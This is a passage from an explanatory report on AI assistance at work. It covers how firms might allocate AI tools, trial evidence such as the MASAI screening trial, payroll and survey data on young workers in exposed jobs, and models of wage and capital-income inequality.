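The length of a pilot also matters because some gains come late. In the six-month trial by Dillon and colleagues, the assistant mainly changed what workers could change by themselves, such as time spent on email, rather than what required coordination with colleagues. A pilot of a few weeks would favour people whose work depends little on colleagues. No known trial of AI assistance has given everyone a tool, withdrawn it where it helped least, and compared the result with a simpler rule.

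### Different training and safeguards

An employer can also give everyone the tool but vary the support that comes with it. In the example with a cost of $900, the lower half gain $808 each, so the firm loses $92 on each of them. Giving them the tool would be worth it if $100 of extra training per person raised their average gain by more than about $192. Alex Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, points to survey evidence that encouragement from managers and training in using the tools are important for closing the gap between AI's effects in controlled studies and in real workplaces.

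Safeguards could matter most for people who still have to learn the job. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes experiments by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants. AI assistance improved people's immediate results, but when they later worked without it, their results were about 0.42 standard deviations lower. The loss was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. A firm could therefore set the assistant to give new staff a hint first and a full answer only later.

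But the participants chose what to ask for, and those who wanted hints may have been more motivated to begin with. Researchers would have to assign a hints-first setting at random to find out whether it protects learning. The setting does have a practical advantage over withholding the tool, because a worker who is misjudged gets a slower answer instead of losing the whole gain.

### Targeting tasks

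Gains vary with the task as well as the person. For the radiologists, the gain depended on how accurate the AI was on each X-ray. Many systems output a confidence score, which a hospital can use to divide up the work.

A 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023) concluded that it was best to give cases either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and overlooked that it partly repeated what they already knew. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), which reports a later experiment, found that it was best to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction on these cases added negligible benefit.

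The largest test of dividing work in this way is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as is normal. In the other, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists while the rest went to one. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers without more false alarms.

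Cancers that appeared between screenings were also slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The trial showed, as intended, that the new method was not worse, but it is weaker evidence that the method prevents such cancers. The AI also helped radiologists find cancers on the scans, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans.

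Choosing which tasks to use the tool on avoids rationing it among staff, but an AI must be able to score the tasks reliably beforehand. That is easier for a stream of similar scans than for a consultant's varied work.

### The largest total or the smallest gap

If the weakest workers gain most, giving them the tool first raises total output the most and narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Otherwise the two aims conflict. Suppose a firm has one licence to give to either of two workers. The weaker one, whose output is worth $50,000 a year, would produce $800 more with it, and the stronger one, whose output is worth $80,000, would produce $1,200 more. Giving it to the stronger worker would add $400 more to total output but widen the gap between them.

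| Who gets the licence | Total output | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $130,000 | $30,000 |
| Weaker worker | $130,800 | $29,200 |
| Stronger worker | $131,200 | $31,200 |

Giving the tool to the weaker worker produces $400 less output than giving it to the stronger one, but leaves the gap between them $2,000 smaller. It is the better choice only if a dollar of gain to the weaker worker is valued at least 1.5 times as much as a dollar to the stronger one. If licences cost less than $800, the firm should buy two. The gap would then grow by $400, but both workers would be better off than if the firm had given the tool to neither to keep the gap from growing.

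Sharma and Wilder calculated how much extra weight a planner must give to needier people's gains before helping the worst-off first becomes a better rule than ranking people by predicted gain. In the trials where ranking by gain worked, the planner usually had to value a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of need at least 4.5 times as much as a gain to someone at the 25th. In two of the five trials, helping the worst-off first did at least as well without any extra weight, because the researchers could not predict the gains accurately.

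*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a Kenyan cash transfer programme, giving money only to the most deprived was unattractive unless the planner had extremely redistributive preferences. According to the 2022 working paper version, a planner who used simpler prediction models could reach a different conclusion. Cash transfers are meant to relieve poverty, whereas an employer may care about a performance gap mainly because it affects morale, promotion or how much staff learn. The employer therefore has to choose how much weight to give to gains for weaker performers, because no trial can determine that.

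### Fairness and the law

A weak predictor misjudges many individuals. If predicted and actual gains have a correlation of 0.3, about 40% of the workers in the half predicted to gain least would gain more than the median worker. A firm can defend using such a predictor because it saves money on average, but that argument is less convincing to a person who misses out. Mistakes may also persist, because people who never get the tool can't get good at using it and may score badly on the next test too. And if low scores earn a licence, some people will do badly on purpose.

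Traits that predict gains can correlate with traits that the law protects. Novices are younger on average, so giving the tool to the least experienced first leaves out more older workers. In the United States, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over, and an employer whose rule disadvantages them may have to show that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a test that screens out far more people of one sex or ethnic group may be unlawful unless it is related to the job and necessary for the business. It is less clear how far these laws apply to software licences, and the answer probably depends on whether going without one affects pay or promotion. A worker with dyslexia might be entitled to a writing assistant as an accommodation, even if the employer expects them to gain little from it.

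The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. A model used to pick staff for AI-assisted work could fall into that category, which would bring duties such as human oversight and record-keeping.

When licences are scarce and predictions are weak, a lottery avoids most of these problems. It is fair in that it uses no personal traits, and it gives the firm a comparison group from which to learn who gains. If the test in the example is as good as the firm believes, choosing 500 workers by lottery instead would cost the firm about $96,000 a year.

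## Records of use, jobs and pay

An employer that gives an AI tool to its weakest staff may narrow the gaps between its workers. AI's effect on income differences across a country also depends on who uses it, whom firms hire and who owns the technology. Trials provide little evidence on these questions, so researchers use surveys, usage logs, payroll records and models of the labour market. These cover far more people, but none involves assigning AI at random.

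### What trials leave out

Several well-known trials found that weaker or less experienced workers gained most from AI. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) accept these results but argue that they don't support the common conclusion that AI will reduce inequality. Most trials give everyone the same task, but people in different jobs do different tasks, and AI may help more with the tasks of well-paid workers. If AI raises lawyers' output but not cleaners', the pay gap between the two jobs could grow even while the gap between strong and weak lawyers shrinks. Hosseini and Lichtinger report suggestive evidence of this kind, with larger predicted gains in occupations that need more expertise.

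The same problem arises within a profession. A junior lawyer drafts memos, while a partner manages clients and plans strategy. If both draft the same memo in an experiment, the junior may gain more from AI. But at work, AI may be able to do much of the junior's job and little of the partner's.

Trials also start with people who already have the job, so they can't measure a firm's decision not to hire. Suppose customers bring a firm 120 problems an hour. Its 45 experienced support agents solve 2 each, and its 30 novices solve 1 each. AI raises the novices' output to 1.5 but doesn't change the experienced agents' output. A trial would find that AI halved the gap between the two groups, whatever the firm then did about staffing. The firm could handle the same 120 problems with only 20 novices, and the ten it no longer needed would gain nothing. If better support brought in 15 more problems an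 hour, it would need all 30. Or it might keep every novice and let some experienced agents go, since novices are now closer to them in output and probably cheaper.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also describe a way AI could reduce inequality outside the trials. If it lowers the skill needed to enter well-paid occupations, more people will compete for those jobs, and pay in them may fall. In their model, this effect narrows pay gaps while productivity gains widen them, and they leave open which effect is stronger.

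### Who uses AI

A tool can't help people who don't use it. Bailey (2026), in *Who Benefits From AI?*, reports these figures from the US Census Bureau on the share of adults who use AI:

| Comparison | Higher share | Lower share |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | $150,000 or more: 77% | under $25,000: 42% |
| Education | bachelor's degree: 75% | no high school diploma: 33% |
| Sex | men: 62% | women: 53% |

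The income figures count anyone who had used AI even once in the previous two months. Daily use differs more between income groups. In a Financial Times and Focaldata poll of American and British workers, over 60% of high earners used AI every day, compared with 16% of lower earners.

Gaps in use this large could reverse an equalising result. In the Argentine trial, AI cut the gap between the education groups from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14. If only 33% of the less educated and 75% of the more educated had the tool, as in the education row above, and those who had it gained as much as in the trial, the average gains would be 0.41 (33% of 1.24) and 0.62 (75% of 0.83). The gap would then grow to 0.76. This is only an illustration, because the American and Argentine groups are not the same.

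Low use doesn't always mean a missed gain, because a cleaner has fewer tasks that a chatbot can help with than an accountant does. But some of the gap in use seems to exist because people haven't been introduced to the tools. According to Google research that Bailey cites, a single training session tripled daily AI use among British women. This shows that use can change quickly, but not how much the new users gained.

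Among people who had used AI, 53% of those in households earning over $150,000 told the Census Bureau it made them more productive, compared with 30% in households earning under $25,000. In Anthropic's survey of 81,000 Claude users, which Bailey also cites, high earners and low-wage workers reported the largest gains. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong, as they were for the developers METR studied. Anthropic's survey also leaves out everyone who tried Claude and gave up.

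### Expertise in coding sessions

Usage logs record what people did with a tool rather than what they remember doing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in that task on a five-point scale, based on how precise the instructions were, what the user asked Claude to check, and whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

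The model also judged whether people achieved their goals. A "verified success" also required firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up without any code after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions in the same month that involved similar work of similar estimated value. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

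The gap between novices and experts is a difference between users, not an effect of Claude, since experts would also do better without it. If experts would have completed 20% of these tasks alone and novices none, then completion rates of 33% and 15% with Claude mean that experts gained 13 points and novices 15. If experts would have completed only 5% alone, they gained 28 points, nearly twice as much as novices. The logs are consistent with both cases because nobody did the same work without Claude.

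The ratings of expertise and success also overlap. Asking Claude to run tests can raise a user's expertise rating, and passing tests can turn a success into a verified one. Part of the gap in verified success may therefore reflect a habit of testing rather than better results. This is less of a problem for the gap in partial success, but both ratings still come from the same transcript. Anthropic, which sells the tool, acknowledges that it couldn't observe whether anyone went on to use the code.

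Like the theory of mind ratings, these ratings can't be used to predict in advance who will gain most. But an employer could measure knowledge of the task beforehand, and the logs suggest that this would predict gains better than job title.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for signs of AI in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, a rating of how far language models could speed up or take over an occupation's tasks.

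Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

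Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Among young workers, the rate of leaving fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly differed with exposure, though the records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares.

Employment growth varied with how people in an occupation used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to measure how often people in each occupation had Claude do a task for them and how often they worked on it with Claude. In occupations where the first kind of use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. For workers over 50, the difference was under 1 point. Occupations with more joint work showed no such slowdown, and their employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster.

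Customer support is one of the occupations in which young people's employment fell, but new support agents also gained most from the AI assistant at the American software company. Both findings can be true, as in the example of the firm with 120 problems an hour, because the trial measured gains among novices who had jobs, while the payroll records show how many novices have jobs.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations, using the online CVs of 65 million Americans at more than 280,000 firms. The paper counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised for staff to build generative AI into its work. After adoption, junior employment fell sharply compared with other firms, while senior employment barely changed. This measure is closer to a firm's own decision to use AI, but firms choose when to adopt, and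 one already planning to employ fewer juniors may be more likely to invest in AI.

### The dispute over causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their payroll findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Education is the most serious rival explanation, because exposed jobs usually require a degree and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of recent graduates. Before adjustment, young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap was 9 points and only weakly significant. In occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, exposure made little difference. But AI may be especially good at tasks that rely on textbook knowledge, so adjusting for education could remove part of its effect. The researchers therefore treat the two estimates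 as a range.

The gap also began to change before ChatGPT was released. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points early in the pandemic and had lost that gain by late 2022. A return to normal would explain that fall, but not the further fall of 17 points since then.

Interest rates rose shortly before ChatGPT's release, but adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to them changes the estimate from 17.9 to 17.8 points. Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it makes new staff harder to train and is common in exposed jobs. Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI and junior hiring. In the payroll data, adjusting for their measure of remote work leaves a gap of 15 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect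 that the results differ because they come from different data.

The decline may be smaller nationwide than in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large official survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only 2 points, which is within the margin of error, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which may explain some of the difference.

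*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish surveys on chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, it ruled out average effects larger than 2% on either. People who adopted chatbots tended to move into better-paid occupations, but too few did so to shift average earnings. Adopters chose to use chatbots, so they may have been more ambitious to begin with.

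Leigh (2026) adds in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that, according to the Danish researchers, the firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the fall in early-career jobs in exposed occupations. This seems to contradict the American study of online CVs, but giving staff a chatbot is a smaller step than hiring someone to build AI into the firm's work. The Danish results on earnings and hours also end in late 2024, and the gap in the American payroll data has widened since mid-2025.

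In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the payroll study. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no effect of AI on jobs but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations, and a larger one among the lowest earners. They put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Their wage finding deserves less weight than the payroll study's, because average pay in an occupation can change when different people enter or leave it. In the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by separately examining people who stayed at the same firm and new hires, and found only small differences in pay by exposure.

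### A model in which AI makes tasks easier

Payroll records can't show how pay will change once workers have had time to switch jobs. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) use a model to predict this in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. In the model, workers have five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), and each task requires a certain level of each, from 1 to 7. A worker who falls short by x points on one skill is e^(−0.044x²) times as productive at the task as someone who meets the requirement, other things being equal. The 0.044 comes from data on the careers and wages of Americans born around 1960.

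AI can change a task in three ways. It can make everyone faster by the same proportion, take over the task completely, or lower the skill that the task requires, which Althoff and Reichardt call simplification. In their middle scenario for AI progress, the most common simplification is one point. Suppose a task requires a verbal skill of 5 and AI lowers that to 4:

| Worker's verbal skill | Productivity before | Productivity after | Gain |
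|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| 2 | 67% | 84% | 25% |

The least skilled gain most in this model because it assumes that the penalty for a skill shortfall grows with the square of its size. They can also move into occupations that used to be too hard for them, which lowers pay there.

In the middle scenario, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%. The ratio falls by 13% if AI progresses slowly and by 33% if it progresses fast. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

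Althoff and Reichardt got their simplification scores by asking language models how much skill each of 19,530 tasks would require with and without AI. They found some support in job advertisements, which have used less specialist vocabulary since 2022 for the occupations with the highest scores. They also point to the trials in which weaker workers gained most, including the consulting trial, but copied answers and regression to the mean can produce the same pattern without making anyone more skilled. The method can rate a task as harder with AI, for example because workers have to spot its mistakes, but the scores mostly show simplification. The weak Kenyan firms did worse with an AI adviser, which is hard to explain if AI only lowers the skill a task requires.

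Althoff and Reichardt used survey data on who already uses AI at work to estimate the cost of adopting it, as a share of the worker's output. The cost ranges from 28% for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly to 22% for the quarter who learn fastest. When the model includes these costs, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%. With so little wage growth, large gains for some workers would have to come with losses for others.

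The model also has no unemployment, so everyone who leaves a shrinking occupation finds another job. It therefore can't represent young people whom no firm hires, a possibility that the payroll records raise.

Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, keep skill requirements fixed and model what happens when AI takes over some of a job's tasks. In their model, office workers who are best at processing information lose pay, because AI now does what they were good at. Colleagues who are better with customers gain, because they can spend more time with them. The largest gains go to people who could not do the information work and now enter these jobs. As in Benzell and Myers's model, predicting who gains requires knowing each worker's skill at each task. Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's output fixed, so they leave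 out the fall in pay that could follow if automation made office work cheaper.

### Owners of capital

These models and records all concern income from work. Leigh argues that pay could become more equal while total income becomes less equal, because when AI takes over a task, the money that used to pay a worker goes to whoever owns the AI. He draws on a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, so the people who already own the most gain the most, and the higher returns compound over time.

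Suppose one person earns $30,000 and owns nothing, while another earns $90,000 and has $1 million invested at 4%. AI raises the first person's pay by 10%, leaves the second's unchanged and raises the return on investments to 6%:

| | Lower earner | Higher earner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay before | $30,000 | $90,000 | 3.0 |
| Pay after | $33,000 | $90,000 | 2.7 |
| Total income before | $30,000 | $130,000 | 4.3 |
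| Total income after | $33,000 | $150,000 | 4.5 |

The pay gap narrows, but the gap in total income widens. In this example, any return above 5.3% reverses the result.

Althoff and Reichardt's formula gives a rough idea of how much income could shift from workers to owners of capital. Before AI, workers in their model receive all of an occupation's revenue. If AI takes over 22% of an occupation's work, about the share of tasks it can do alone in their middle scenario, workers receive about 80% and the owners of the AI and other capital receive the remaining 20%. The 24% fall in wage inequality does not count this capital income. They acknowledge that wealth could gain more than wages, and that the high cost of building AI could concentrate profits in a few firms. They also note that AI is cheap to use, which could help small businesses compete with large ones.

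Leigh's concern about a few dominant AI providers is a forecast. Competition could lead providers to pass most of the gain on to customers as lower prices, and the effect on inequality also depends on how widely people own shares, including through pension funds.
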